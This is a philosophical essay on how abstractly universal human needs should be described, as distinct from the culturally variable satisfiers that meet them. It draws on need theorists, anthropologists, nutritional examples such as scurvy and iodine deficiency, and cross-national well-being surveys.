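# The level-of-abstraction problem in telling universal needs from culturally specific satisfiers

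## What needs and satisfiers are, and why the line between them is disputed

Many theories of human well-being distinguish needs, which all people share, from satisfiers, which are the things that meet those needs and which differ between cultures. Development economics, social policy and humanitarian work all use this distinction. It lets a theorist say that everyone needs nourishment without saying whether they should eat rice, maize or bread. The level-of-abstraction problem is that the same item can count as a need or a satisfier, depending on how abstractly someone describes it. "Education" sounds like something everybody needs, while "schooling to the age of sixteen" sounds like one society's way of providing it. But if someone describes the need as "understanding", education itself starts to look like one of several ways to meet it.

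A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not she wants it. A want is something she desires, and she can have either without the other. A diabetic, for example, needs insulin even if she has never heard of it. In *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* (2014), the British social-policy scholar Ian Gough argues that whether someone needs clean water depends on human physiology and on what the water does for her health, while whether she prefers Bowie to the Beatles depends on her own attitudes. Gough, who developed his theory with Len Doyal in their 1991 book *A Theory of Human Need*, counts harm as serious when it significantly impairs a person's pursuit of the goals she values, whatever they are, and not merely when she feels anxious or unhappy.

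A satisfier is a good, service, activity, relationship or institution through which a person meets a need. Gough takes the distinction from the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef. Max-Neef, Elizalde and Hopenhayn, in *Development and Human Needs* (1991), argued that people who think of needs as endless and different in every culture have confused needs with satisfiers. On their account the needs are few and the same everywhere, and a culture's choice of satisfiers is part of what defines it. (Max-Neef's own use of the word is narrower than Gough's. In a later, shorter version of the chapter he puts economic goods in a third tier, as objects that make a satisfier work more or less well.)

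Statements of need, such as "She needs a ladder", usually leave out the purpose. The full form is "A needs x in order to y", and the claim carries moral weight only if y matters. In *Conceptualising Human Needs and Wellbeing*, the development scholar Des Gasper (2007) says that A needs x if x is a necessary condition for A to achieve y, and y is either an approved priority or necessary for something else that is one. He traces this formula to philosophers such as Brian Barry and David Wiggins. In his handbook entry *Needs*, Gasper adds the words "in the given context", which matter because needs can change with circumstances. People need rice if the only shop within reach sells nothing else, but they would not need it if they moved to a city.

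The formula also repeats, since whatever is y in one sentence can be x in another that names a further purpose. So the same thing can be both a satisfier of one need and a need that other things satisfy.

### Means to an end, and kinds of a thing

People need health to pursue almost any goal. Staying healthy requires nutrition, which requires calories, among other things. A household in Senegal might get many of its calories from rice, eaten as thieboudienne, a dish of rice, fish and vegetables. Few people would call thieboudienne a universal need or health a local custom, so the universal part of this chain stops somewhere between them. The chain can look like a series of descriptions, each a little more specific than the last.

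Defining "more abstract" shows what is wrong with that picture. A description W is more abstract than a description N when everything that meets N also meets W, but some things meet W without meeting N. "Food" is more abstract than "thieboudienne" because all thieboudienne is food, but not all food is thieboudienne. The ordering is only partial, because some pairs can't be ranked. Neither "rice" nor "bread" is more abstract than the other.

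The test fails at the top of the chain. Food is a causal means to health, not a kind of health, and a well-nourished person can still have tuberculosis. "Health" is therefore not a more abstract description of what "food" describes. The chain combines a means-end relation, between a thing and the purpose it serves, with specification, between a general thing and a particular form of it. The middle of the chain is harder to classify than either end. Taking in enough calories is part of being nourished, and rice is a food that contains calories, not a part or kind of calorie.

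The need/satisfier distinction conflates level of generality with position in a causal sequence. Gasper writes in his 2007 chapter that separating needs from satisfiers allows theorists to distinguish both levels of generality and stages in causal sequences. A table in *Needs* merges the two. It lays out Doyal and Gough's theory from left to right, from the avoidance of serious harm through health and autonomy to nourishment, health care and education, and then to particular local satisfiers. The column that contains health care and education has two labels, "Needs level 2" and "Satisfier level 1". The last column, "Needs level 4", holds social preconditions such as production and political authority. Political authority is further back in the causal sequence that leads to a meal or a clinic, not a more specific description of either, but the numbering treats it as one more step down the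 same scale.

Confusing these relations matters in practice because each leads people to consider different alternatives. Gasper reports a 2003 study of humanitarian emergencies in which Darcy and Hofmann found aid workers using "need" for a basic human need (food), for the lack of it (these people need food) and for a particular response (these people need food aid). They warned that assessments of need were turning into decisions about the response. An agency that thinks of relief grain as a kind of food will consider other foods as alternatives. If it thinks of the grain shipment as a means of getting people fed, it can also consider cash and paid work.

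The two relations also call for different arguments. Researchers can study physiology to find out whether better nutrition improves health, but whether memorising scripture counts as a kind of education depends partly on what "education" means, so a clinical trial can't settle it.

If rice is necessary for someone, then food is necessary for her too, because rice is food, but needing food does not imply needing rice. A claim of need that holds at one level of abstraction therefore holds at every more abstract level and may fail at every narrower one. A theorist who wants a list of needs that is true of everybody always has a reason to describe them more abstractly.

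### Three modes of need talk

People also disagree about needs partly because they use the word in different senses, which Gasper sorts into three modes. In the descriptive mode, a need is a want, a drive or a potential, and the speaker is only explaining behaviour. In the instrumental mode, a need is whatever an objective requires, whether the objective is good or bad, so a burglar can need a crowbar. In the normative mode, a need is what an endorsed priority requires, and it gives the person who has it a claim on others. Normative needs are a subset of instrumental ones. They only partly overlap with drives, since an addict's craving may serve no endorsed priority, and a diabetic who has never heard of insulin needs it but feels no drive towards it. The definition of need given above, which refers to serious harm, belongs to the normative mode.

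Even specialists often slip between modes. Gasper describes a workshop during a British research project of 1993–95 at which psychologists, economists, philosophers, sociologists and anthropologists, most of whom had been reading about needs for decades, switched usages almost from one sentence to the next. He argues persuasively that people slide between descriptive and instrumental talk because both are morally neutral, and between instrumental and normative talk because both use the same "in order to" logic. People can therefore move from describing a drive to claiming an entitlement without arguing for it.

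Keeping the modes apart removes some false disputes, because a psychologist's list of drives and a philosopher's list of entitlements can differ without either being wrong. But it does not settle the level of abstraction at which to separate needs from satisfiers. As Gasper himself points out, that distinction arises within every mode, for drives as well as entitlements.

The American psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose hierarchy of needs is probably still the best-known theory in the field, encountered the level problem while working in the descriptive mode. In *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), one of his conditions for an adequate theory was that a classification of motives must deal with "the problem of levels of specificity or generalization". He gave an example from physiology, where one might expect the number of needs to be fixed. Research on homeostasis, the body's regulation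 of its own blood, had produced a list of constants that included water, salt, sugar, protein, fat, calcium and oxygen, and other minerals, hormones and vitamins could be added. Maslow concluded that listing the fundamental physiological needs was impossible as well as useless, because they could come to "almost any number one might wish", depending on how specific the description was.

Maslow's own remedy was to classify motives by their goals, because there are usually several cultural paths to the same goal. This leaves open how broadly to describe a goal, which could be calcium, minerals or nutrition. Gough rejects Maslow's theory because it concerns what drives people rather than what they must have. But the counting problem also arises for needs in this normative sense, because people who go without calcium or vitamins come to harm whether or not they crave them, and each could still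 count as a separate need.

### How five lists class the same items

The effect is easiest to see by looking up a few items in well-known lists. Most of these lists include food, education (or literacy) and medical care in some form.

Max-Neef and his co-authors name nine fundamental needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. Doyal and Gough recognise two basic needs, health and autonomy. They place eleven "intermediate needs" below these, meaning properties of satisfiers that promote health or autonomy in every culture. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2007) lists capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do or be, as distinct from the goods she has. The International Labour Organization (ILO) proposed a basic needs programme at its 1976 World Employment Conference, which delegations from 121 states attended.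 The Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a British think tank, reprinted the conference's definition in *Basic Needs* (1978), and the United Nations economist Sidney Dell quotes its central passage in *Basic needs or comprehensive development* (1978). The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, lists rights, but it covers many of the same things.

| List | Fixed for everyone | Food | Education or literacy | Medical care |
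|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Neef and colleagues | Nine fundamental needs | Satisfier of subsistence | Education is a satisfier of understanding | Curative and preventive systems are satisfiers of protection |
| Doyal and Gough, as restated by Gough | Two basic needs and eleven intermediate needs | Intermediate need ("nutritional food"), serving health | Intermediate need ("appropriate education"), serving autonomy | Intermediate need ("appropriate health care"), serving health |
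| Nussbaum | Capabilities | Being adequately nourished is part of bodily health | Adequate education, including literacy, is part of the capability for sense, imagination and thought | The entry on bodily health mentions good health, not medical care |
| ILO programme, in ODI and Dell | Headings only; each country sets its own standards | Basic need, under private consumption | Basic need, under essential services; no mention of literacy | Basic need ("health facilities"), under essential services |
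| Universal Declaration | Rights | Part of the right to an adequate standard of living (Article 25) | A right of its own (Article 26); no mention of literacy | Part of the right to an adequate standard of living (Article 25) |

Food is a satisfier in the first row and a basic need in the fourth, but the two positions are mostly compatible. Max-Neef accepts that people must eat, and the ILO delegates valued food only for keeping people alive and well. They differ in whether they apply the word "need" to food or to what food is for. Gough applies it to both. He lists nutritional food among the universal characteristics of satisfiers, yet earlier in the same paper, when introducing satisfiers, he writes that the needs for food and shelter apply to all peoples.

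The disagreement over education is harder to put down to vocabulary. Max-Neef and his colleagues class formal and informal education as satisfiers of the need for understanding, along with study, investigation, early stimulation and meditation. On their scheme, a person who cannot read might still meet that need in some other way, but on Nussbaum's she falls short, because the universal list explicitly includes literacy. A ministry would spend its money differently depending on which scheme it followed.

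In four of the five rows, "adequate" or "appropriate" modifies something on the universal side, as in adequate food, appropriate health care, an adequate education and an adequate standard of living. These adjectives allow for local variation, because the drafters can name an item and leave its amount and form to somebody else. The ILO conference did this explicitly. According to Dell, the organisation's Director-General had proposed minimum targets for the entire international community, but the conference rejected a worldwide standard and invited each country to set its own. Its declaration calls basic needs a "country-specific and dynamic concept". Max-Neef doesn't need such adjectives here because the whole item is already variable in his scheme.

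People in the basic-needs movement also disagreed about which items were ends and which were means. ODI found "considerable diversity of opinion" on the question. Employment is the oddest case. The ILO's employment programme had begun with measures to create productive jobs and had then turned towards raising the incomes of the poor, as the economist Guy Standing recalls in *Basic Needs and Division of Labour*. The 1976 declaration treats employment as a means, because it yields output and income, and as an end, because it gives a person self-respect and a sense of being a worthy member of society.

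Critics took this as a sign that the lists had no real basis. Dell thought the line between basic and non-basic needs was "bound to be arbitrary" once it covered shelter, clothing and furniture as well as nutrition, and he doubted that the science was firm even for nutrition. The economist Nicholas Stern, in a 1989 survey that Gasper quotes, asked which needs were basic, who decided, and in what sense a need could be basic if people who could afford to meet it chose not to. The last question is fairly easy to answer, because people can need something without wanting it. Gasper replies to the others that some needs, such as literacy and freedom from easily controlled diseases, can be specified well enough to satisfy a sceptic. He adds that Stern, as chief economist of the World Bank, later endorsed the Millennium Development Goals, which specified needs in roughly this way. But a precise target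 can still be set at the wrong level of abstraction. Measuring literacy precisely doesn't show that everybody needs literacy itself, rather than understanding or the ability to find things out.

Max-Neef also admits that the evidence is too thin to establish with certainty that his nine needs are constant across history and culture, so he relies on common sense and "socio-cultural sensitivity". Even perfect evidence might not be enough, because it could show that every known society teaches its children without settling whether to call the constant thing teaching, education or understanding. If two drafters know all the facts about what happens to people who cannot read, and one writes "literacy" where the other writes "understanding", has either of them made a mistake?

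## Whether a list of needs must be either empty or parochial

A list of needs can be so general that it is beyond dispute but of no practical use. "Everyone needs whatever keeps them alive and makes life good" is true, but a health minister can't draw up a budget from it. "Everyone needs twelve years of schooling" is easier to budget for, but it may be true only where employers ask for certificates. Reviewing Doyal and Gough's *A Theory of Human Need* for New Left Review in 1993, the British philosopher Kate Soper wrote that the more abstract a claim about universal needs is, the less controversy it is likely to cause, but the less guidance it gives on what to provide.

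Soper's example is Aristotle, who says in the *Metaphysics* that a condition is necessary if life or the good is impossible without it. Even a committed relativist could agree with that. But Soper suspects that if Aristotle had gone on to say what the good consists of, he would have listed meat, wine, leisure and democratic institutions for male citizens and something else for women and slaves, and relativists could easily have criticized his list.

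As an argument, the dilemma has three premises:

1. A claim about needs can guide provision only if it is specific.
2. Specific claims about needs are true only in some cultures.
3. Claims that are true in all cultures are too abstract to guide provision.

The argument's conclusion is that no claim about needs is both universal and useful. This follows if useful claims must be specific and specific claims are always local, so the last premise, which nearly restates the conclusion, is unnecessary. A single claim that is both universal and useful would refute the argument in this form.

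Soper's own wording is more careful. She describes a trade-off, which one example would not refute. The trade-off is real, because making a true claim of need more abstract cannot make it false. But this leaves open how specific a claim can be before it stops being true of everyone, and the answer may differ for food and education.

Soper is not a relativist herself. She praises Doyal and Gough for facing the problem, though she objects to some of the standards they set. She also thinks relativism does more political harm than their universalism, because it lets people pass off indifference to others' deprivation as respect for cultural difference.

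### Geertz and "fake universals"

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had already made a similar argument about customs in *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man* (1966). He criticized anthropologists such as Bronislaw Malinowski and Clyde Kluckhohn, who looked for features that all cultures share and tried to trace them to constants of human biology, psychology and social life. Geertz demanded that such universals be "substantial ones and not empty categories", and he thought that none could be. He argued that calling religion an empirical universal implies that it has the same content everywhere, which it plainly does not. Aztec priests cut out the hearts of living captives, while the Zuni of New Mexico danced for rain. A definition broad enough to cover both, such as "man's most fundamental orientation to reality", gives very little information about either. He made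 the same complaint about marriage, trade and even shelter, and borrowed the anthropologist A. L. Kroeber's name for them, "fake universals".

Geertz's best example comes from Kluckhohn, who noted that Zuni culture prized restraint and Kwakiutl culture encouraged people to show off. Kluckhohn concluded that both peoples shared a universal value, since each prized the distinctive norms of its own culture. Geertz called this "sheer evasion". He was right, because any norms a people had would have confirmed the claim.

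But Geertz asks too much when he says that a universal must have the same content everywhere. Things can share one feature and differ in all the others. Every living person has a blood pressure, though their readings differ. A universal claim has to leave out only the content that varies, and researchers have to find out in each case how much is left. Sometimes a good deal is left. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the use of fire among the traits of all known human populations, along with music, language and ownership. The claim that people everywhere use fire is definite, and it could have turned out to be false.

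Geertz also wanted a true likeness of humanity, which a theory of needs doesn't have to supply. For that purpose, he found it little help to know that people everywhere protect themselves from rain and sun. But to a relief agency in a Himalayan winter, it matters that people without shelter die of cold, even if that fact is dull.

A custom is universal if all societies practise it, whereas a need is universal if anyone who lacks the thing needed comes to serious harm. A whole society can therefore fail to meet a universal need. Before iodised salt was introduced, a lack of iodine made goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, common throughout some Alpine valleys. A survey of what people there ate would not have shown that they needed more iodine.

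### Specific requirements that hold everywhere

Vitamin C and iodine are the clearest counterexamples to the premise that specific claims are only locally true. Humans, unlike most mammals, can't make their own vitamin C, because the gene for the last step no longer works. The body needs the vitamin to make sound collagen, the protein that holds skin, gums and blood vessels together. People who get almost none develop scurvy, usually within a few months. Their gums bleed, old wounds can reopen, and eventually they die. In an experiment in Sheffield during the Second World War, volunteers went without vitamin C until they showed signs of scurvy, and about 10 milligrams a day was enough to prevent or cure it.

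The body uses iodine to make thyroid hormones. The World Health Organization recommends 150 micrograms a day for adults and 250 during pregnancy. Adults who get too little can develop goitre, and a severe shortage during pregnancy can leave the child with a permanent intellectual disability.

These claims are about as specific as a claim of need can be, since they specify a substance, an amount and the harm that follows without it, and they are true of people in every culture. They also guide provision. Many governments, knowing that people need iodine, now require producers to add it to salt. But the claims don't require a particular diet. People can get vitamin C from oranges, potatoes or the raw whale skin that Inuit communities eat, and iodine from seaweed, fish or milk.

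The need for vitamin C meets another of Geertz's demands, that a universal be grounded in a particular biological, psychological or social process. He complained that anthropologists usually just put an institution next to a requirement, such as dining customs next to metabolism, and suggested a connection. He thought no one could state such a connection precisely enough to test it, but physiologists can do so for scurvy.

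### Abstract standards that judge by results

An abstract claim can also be useful without being made more specific, because it can rule things out. "Everyone must be adequately nourished" doesn't specify what a refugee camp should serve, but it does imply that the camp has failed if its residents are ill from their diet. *Epidemiological patterns of scurvy among Ethiopian refugees* (Desenclos et al., 1989) reports that many Ethiopian refugees in camps in Somalia and Sudan developed scurvy in the 1980s on relief rations that contained very little vitamin C. We can judge those rations inadequate without specifying what the refugees should have eaten instead.

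Judging by results can also help people find out what to provide. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six different treatments to twelve sailors with scurvy, two men to each. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind could see this without knowing anything about vitamins, which chemists would not isolate for well over a century.

Len Doyal makes a similar moral argument in *Thinking about Human Need*, his reply to Soper. If every need is the product of a particular culture, he says, pluralists can't explain why it is wrong to seriously harm vulnerable people in the name of cultural purity. And if they defend pluralism by saying it helps people flourish, they are relying on a universal idea of flourishing. This argument works against relativists who also want to condemn oppression, as most do, but a more thoroughgoing relativist could decline to condemn it.

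Judging by results works only when people can agree on what counts as a bad result. Almost everyone would count bleeding gums. It is harder to say what would show that a person lacked understanding. An examiner who set a reading test would already have assumed that understanding requires literacy.

### Whether education, respect and participation are different

A relativist can accept everything about vitamins and reply that it concerns only bodies. Human biochemistry is much the same in Lima and Lagos, so nobody should be surprised that bodily needs are too. The needs in dispute are social ones, such as education, respect and participation, and these depend on the society a person lives in. (The British sociologist Peter Townsend, for example, defined poverty by what was customary in a person's own society.)

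This reply has some force, because many social satisfiers work only if other people recognize them. A bow shows respect only among people who understand it as respectful, and casting a vote is a way of participating only if officials count it. An orange, by contrast, prevents scurvy whether or not the person eating it has heard of vitamins. A scientist can go from "nourishment" to "micronutrients" to a single molecule and still be describing something everybody needs, whereas a more specific description of "being treated with respect" is usually a list of local manners.

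But some social needs are different. Nobody can speak language in general, and a child learns the language of the people around her. Geertz treats the capacity to speak as innate and the capacity to speak English as cultural, and he argues that humans are unfinished animals who complete themselves through particular cultures. Yet a child without a language she can perceive suffers serious harm in any society. In 1880 a congress of educators of the deaf in Milan voted for teaching through speech instead of signing, and for decades afterwards many schools forbade their pupils to sign. Some of those children could not hear enough speech to learn it, and children who miss a first language in their early years often never become fully fluent in any. Only other people can meet a child's need for a language she can perceive. We can state that need without mentioning any particular language, and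 it still gives us enough reason to condemn what those schools did.

Education is probably a mixture. Geertz mentions theorists who said educational institutions are so widespread because people need personal growth. That need is defined so loosely that almost any way of bringing up children would satisfy it. But a child who never learns how people around her get food, avoid danger and settle quarrels will be in trouble anywhere. Children everywhere need to learn these things, though most of what they have to learn is local. So the relativist is right that claims about social needs usually stop being universal at a more abstract level than claims about nutrition do, but it doesn't follow that they are empty at that level.

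The psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine offer a finer scale in *Psychological Universals* (2005), which distinguishes four grades, from the strongest claim to the weakest:

- An accessibility universal exists in all cultures, serves the same purpose and comes into play to the same degree.
- A functional universal exists in all cultures and serves the same purpose, but people rely on it more in some cultures than in others.
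- An existential universal exists in all cultures, but people may use it for different purposes and to different degrees.
- A nonuniversal is missing from some cultures. Doing sums by picturing an abacus is an example.

They used the scale to grade psychological processes, but it is useful for needs too. Being treated with contempt might harm people everywhere but harm them more in some places than in others, which would make respect something like a functional universal. Evidence that the importance of respect varies would therefore not prove that it is a local custom.

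The scale doesn't remove the level problem, because a researcher has to choose a description before grading, and the grade depends on that description. Using a mental abacus is a nonuniversal, while people everywhere can judge roughly which of two piles is larger. If one researcher records that a Japanese schoolgirl is "using a mental abacus" and another that she is "thinking about quantities", they will reach opposite verdicts about the same child. Norenzayan and Heine discuss levels of analysis as a separate issue.

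### What surveys across countries have found

Psychologists have tested some of these social needs directly. The best-known study is *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), in which Louis Tay and Ed Diener analysed answers to the Gallup World Poll from 60,865 people in 123 countries between 2005 and 2010. They grouped the poll's questions under six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. They compared the answers with how people rated their lives and with the good and bad feelings they reported.

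People whose needs were met reported higher well-being in every region of the world. Food and shelter were most strongly associated with how people rated their lives, while social support and respect were most strongly associated with positive feelings. Each need was linked to well-being largely regardless of whether the others were met, so respect seemed to matter even to people who were short of food.

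The poll's questions are quite abstract. Respondents report whether they were treated with respect the day before, but the poll does not define respect. They also report whether there were times when they could not afford food that they or their families needed, and each respondent decides how much food that is.

Most of the newer evidence comes from self-determination theory, which recognises three basic psychological needs. Martela and Ryan (2023), in *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being*, define these as autonomy (a sense of volition and self-direction), competence (a sense of mastery and accomplishment) and relatedness (a sense of mutually caring relationships). They consider the evidence for these three relatively strong, but say the exact number and nature of such needs are still open to debate.

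Beiwen Chen and colleagues separated needs from wants in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (2015), a survey of 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Frustration of each need predicted worse mental health. The effects were equivalent in the four countries and did not depend on how much a person wanted the need met. If the needs were only local preferences, people who cared little about autonomy should have suffered less without it.

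The largest European test is more mixed. In *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe*, Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues (2022) analysed survey answers from 48,550 people in 27 countries, collected in 2012 and 2013. Across the whole sample, satisfaction of the three needs together correlated at 0.53 with happiness and −0.46 with symptoms of depression. The result for depression matters more here, because being less happy is not always a serious harm. Separately, competence correlated at −0.39 with depressive symptoms, relatedness at −0.32 and autonomy at −0.23. The link between need satisfaction and well-being was strong in all 27 countries.

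These correlations probably overstate the case. Everyone answered only once, so the data can't show whether unmet needs make people depressed or depression makes them feel incapable and alone. Some of the questions also overlap. One item for competence asks whether people feel accomplishment from what they do, and the measure of meaning in life asks whether they find what they do valuable and worthwhile. People who say yes to one will probably say yes to the other, whatever their needs. The measure of autonomy was also poor. It had only two questions, and their internal consistency was 0.36, when researchers usually want at least 0.7.

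Martela and colleagues predicted that the needs would be roughly equally important in every country. Their model fitted the data much worse when they forced all its effects to be equal across countries than when they let the effects vary. The freer model was bound to fit better, but the equal-effects model's fit was also mediocre by the usual standards. On Norenzayan and Heine's scale, this pattern looks more like a functional universal than an accessibility universal.

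Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, tested the questionnaire that Chen and colleagues had introduced on 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages. The questionnaire has six parts, covering the satisfaction and the frustration of each need, and this structure held partially or strongly across all the groups. This means that people in different countries group the questions in similar ways. It doesn't show that people are harmed without autonomy, since a questionnaire about football and cooking might also have the same structure everywhere.

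Researchers would probably find less agreement if they asked more specific questions. One European survey question is whether people are free to decide how to live their lives, and a student in Helsinki and a grandmother in rural Portugal could both say yes with very different lives in mind. Another is how often people meet friends, relatives or colleagues socially, but once a week might be a lot in one country and very little in another. A third is how people's social activities compare with those of others their age, which builds the local standard into the question.

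The European results are weak evidence that standards vary. Martela and colleagues found that the questions tracked the underlying needs about equally well across countries, but people whose needs were equally satisfied tended to answer differently depending on where they lived. General needs with local standards would produce this pattern, but so would different habits of answering questionnaires, and we can't distinguish the two from these data.

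Still, claims about general needs can be tested. If respect made no difference to people in some region, answers to Gallup's question about it would have predicted nothing there, whereas no survey result could have counted against Kluckhohn's universal value. The surveys are therefore evidence for social needs at an abstract level, although a ministry couldn't learn from them how to meet those needs. None of these studies asked the same people both general and specific questions about the same need, which would be a better test because it would show at what level the agreement between countries broke down.

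### Vague, arbitrary or relative

Critics of need lists often treat three complaints about the line between needs and satisfiers as one. The line is vague if some cases are borderline, arbitrary if there is no good reason to draw it in one place rather than another, and culturally relative if the right place to draw it differs between cultures.

A standard can be vague without being culturally specific, as vitamin C shows. The United States recommends 90 milligrams a day for men, the World Health Organization 45 and Britain's National Health Service 40, although about 10 will prevent scurvy. How much counts as enough is vague, and the recommended figure depends partly on how much more than prevention a committee wants. But nobody thinks that British men need less than half as much vitamin C as American men. A school-leaving age, by contrast, differs between countries but is exact in each.

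Terry Eagleton, in *Self-Realization, Ethics and Socialism*, reports that the philosopher Sean Sayers rejected Nussbaum's list partly because demands such as the promotion of autonomy were "too vague and general" to be much use. Vagueness and generality are separate faults. "Mammal" is more general than "cat" but no vaguer, while "tall Dutch policeman" is fairly specific and still vague. Dell complained that the line around basic needs was bound to be arbitrary once it covered furniture, which may also have been mostly a complaint about vagueness. There is no exact number of chairs that a family needs, but it can still need somewhere to sleep.

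"Relative" is also ambiguous, because a need can be relative to an end without being relative to a culture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, some philosophers deny that needs are objective or fundamental, on the grounds that a claim of need always refers tacitly to some further end. But a pregnant woman needs extra iodine to have a healthy child whether she lives in Nepal or Norway.

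The complaints of vagueness, cultural relativity and arbitrariness each call for a different answer. If a threshold is vague, a government can choose a round number and leave a safety margin. If someone says that a need is relative to a culture, researchers can look for a society where people go without the thing and come to no harm. Soper's dilemma is mainly about cultural relativity, and the vitamin examples answer it for at least some needs, but they don't answer the charge of arbitrariness. "Vitamin C", "micronutrients" and "nourishment" all name something that everyone needs, and a policy could use any of them, so a drafter can't use cultural differences to choose which to put on the list.

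## Whether necessity and substitutability fix the line

A person who has no rice can eat something else, but a person who has no food starves. This suggests a way to separate needs from satisfiers without comparing cultures. An item is a need if people come to harm without it whatever else they have, and only a satisfier if something else could serve the same purpose. Gasper uses a similar idea in *Needs*, where a thing's necessity to an objective depends on whether anything could replace it. Gough makes the related point that a list of needs has to include both education and food, because more education doesn't help someone who is starving.

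The rule correctly classifies rice and food. In other cases, the result depends on what counts as harm and on whether a substitute must be able to do the same job today or only in twenty years.

### Wiggins's definition of an absolute need

The British philosopher David Wiggins worked out the most detailed version of the rule in his essay *Claims of Need* (1985). He separates the instrumental sense of "need" from an absolute sense, in which the purpose of avoiding harm is part of the word's meaning. In *The Philosophy of Need*, Brandon gives the example of Mary, who needs $200 to buy a dress. If she doesn't need the dress, in the absolute sense she doesn't need the $200 either.

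On Wiggins's definition, a person absolutely needs x if going without x will harm her under every acceptable variation in circumstances that is possible within the relevant time-span. "Possible" means realistic, given the economy, technology, politics and history of the moment. "Acceptable" means morally and socially acceptable. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) gives the example that people need money to buy shoes partly because stealing them is unacceptable. If theft were acceptable, they would need the shoes but not the money.

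Wiggins wanted a definition that could show some public claims of need to be false. According to Brandon, the planning of motorways around London in the late 1960s provoked him. The planners thought people needed motorways to reach shops and other places. Wiggins replied that the standing need was for "access" to the facilities people often use, not for "mobility". A city can provide access by moving the shops closer, so "access", the more abstract word, describes something people will still need if the city changes. But the definition doesn't explain why he stopped at "access" rather than going on to "having the goods".

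Absolute needs can be more or less serious, and Wiggins grades them in five ways:

- Badness is how much harm the person will suffer if she goes without.
- Urgency is how soon someone must act to prevent the harm.
- Basicness depends on where the need comes from. A need is basic if it results from a law of nature, an unalterable fact about the environment or the human constitution.
- Entrenchment is how hard it would be to change the circumstances that make the thing necessary.
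- Substitutability is how easily something else could take its place.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Wiggins calls a need vital if the harm from not meeting it is bad, and the need is entrenched and has hardly any substitute. He thinks these are the needs that matter morally. In a later essay, *An Idea we Cannot do Without* (2006), he argues that it is unjust to sacrifice one citizen's vital needs to satisfy the mere desires of a larger number.

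Degrees of substitutability make sense if they measure how close a person is to having a substitute. She can't already have one, because if something else would protect her just as well, the definition implies that she doesn't need x at all. Suppose a nurse finishes her shift after the last bus has gone. She needs a car if waiting two hours for the morning bus counts as harm, but if it doesn't, a car or a bus will do. Her need for a car is therefore highly substitutable, because a slightly lower standard would remove it, whereas no small change in the standard would remove a diabetic's need for insulin.

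### What counts as harm, and what kind of necessity

Wiggins never says precisely what he means by harm. David Braybrooke offered a more definite standard in *Meeting Needs* (1987). He separates adventitious needs, which come with a particular project, such as a climber's need for rope, from course-of-life needs, such as sleep, which people in a society typically have whatever their projects are. For Braybrooke, something is a basic need if a person without it could not carry out the four social roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. He used this test and earlier lists to draw up his own list of needs, which includes food, water, rest, companionship, education, social acceptance, recreation, sexual activity and freedom from harassment.

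Researchers can check the list against the roles by looking for people who lack an item but still manage all four. Sexual activity probably fails this check, since plenty of celibate people vote, work, keep house and bring up adopted children. But Braybrooke's test moves the level problem from the needs to the roles, because someone still has to decide how abstractly to describe the roles. A herder on foot is a worker if the word covers anyone who helps to produce what her society lives on, but a worker may need a car if the word means someone who can hold down a job in Houston.

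Garrett Thomson, whose book also appeared in 1987, separates derived needs from fundamental ones. A person has a derived need for something if she needs it only as a means to something else she needs. Her fundamental needs are inescapable, in that she can't get rid of them by changing her goals and will suffer serious harm if they aren't met. Thomson's standard of serious harm is demanding. Colton notes that it excludes impairments from which people would eventually recover without help, so it probably leaves out the need for a painkiller during a bad headache.

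Thomson's distinction helps sort means from ends. A clinic is a means to health, so the need for a clinic is derived. The distinction is less useful for choosing between a general thing and a particular form of it. Getting enough vitamin C is part of being nourished, not a means to it, so a drafter can't decide which need to list by asking which derives from the other.

The philosopher Stephen McLeod argues in *Knowledge of Need* (2011) that the necessity in need is natural, not metaphysical, because a being must be able to lack whatever it needs and still exist, if only briefly. A triangle can't exist without three sides, but nobody would say that it needs them. To need food is to be incapable of surviving unimpaired without it, an incapacity comparable to salt's capacity to dissolve in water. People discover both in similar ways. Gardeners, for example, see that roses die without water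 and infer that roses can't flourish without it.

McLeod also takes the necessity to be *de re*, meaning it belongs to the person herself and not to a way of describing her situation. This helps a little with the level problem. Someone who needs vitamin C needs ascorbic acid, because those are two names for one substance, but replacing "vitamin C" with the more abstract "nourishment" changes what the claim is about.

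Some philosophers hold that people need things only for the sake of somebody's goal, so a person could lose a need by dropping the goal. Per-Erik Liss accepted this, saying that a man who means to starve himself does not need food. McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, replies that even if people always need things *for* something, that something can be an outcome rather than a goal. A plant has no goals, but it will die without water whether or not anyone wants it to live. This seems right, and it means a theory of universal needs doesn't have to find a goal that everybody shares.

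### The definition in terms of sets

Restating Wiggins's definition with sets makes its implications about levels easier to see. He didn't use sets himself, so this is a reconstruction, though it is close to one Colton gives in terms of possible worlds.

Let F be the set of feasible, acceptable futures, all of which share the world's actual history up to now and obey its natural laws. Let H be the set of futures in F in which a person escapes harm, and assume H is not empty. Then she needs x if and only if she has x in every future in H.

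Three results follow:

1. If she needs something specific, she needs everything more general that it entails, as with rice and food. If she eats rice in every member of H, she eats food in every member of H.
2. If either of two things is enough, she needs only one or the other. Suppose she gets her vitamin C from oranges alone in some members of H and from potatoes alone in others. Then she doesn't need oranges and she doesn't need potatoes, but she may need "oranges or potatoes".
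3. Widening F can remove needs and never adds any. Putting more futures into F may put more into H, but it takes nothing out. If she has x in every member of the larger H, she already had it in every member of the smaller one. The reverse can fail, because a new future may be one in which she escapes harm without x.

The same reasoning applies to the standard of harm. If we count more things as harm, H shrinks, so she may gain needs but can't lose any.

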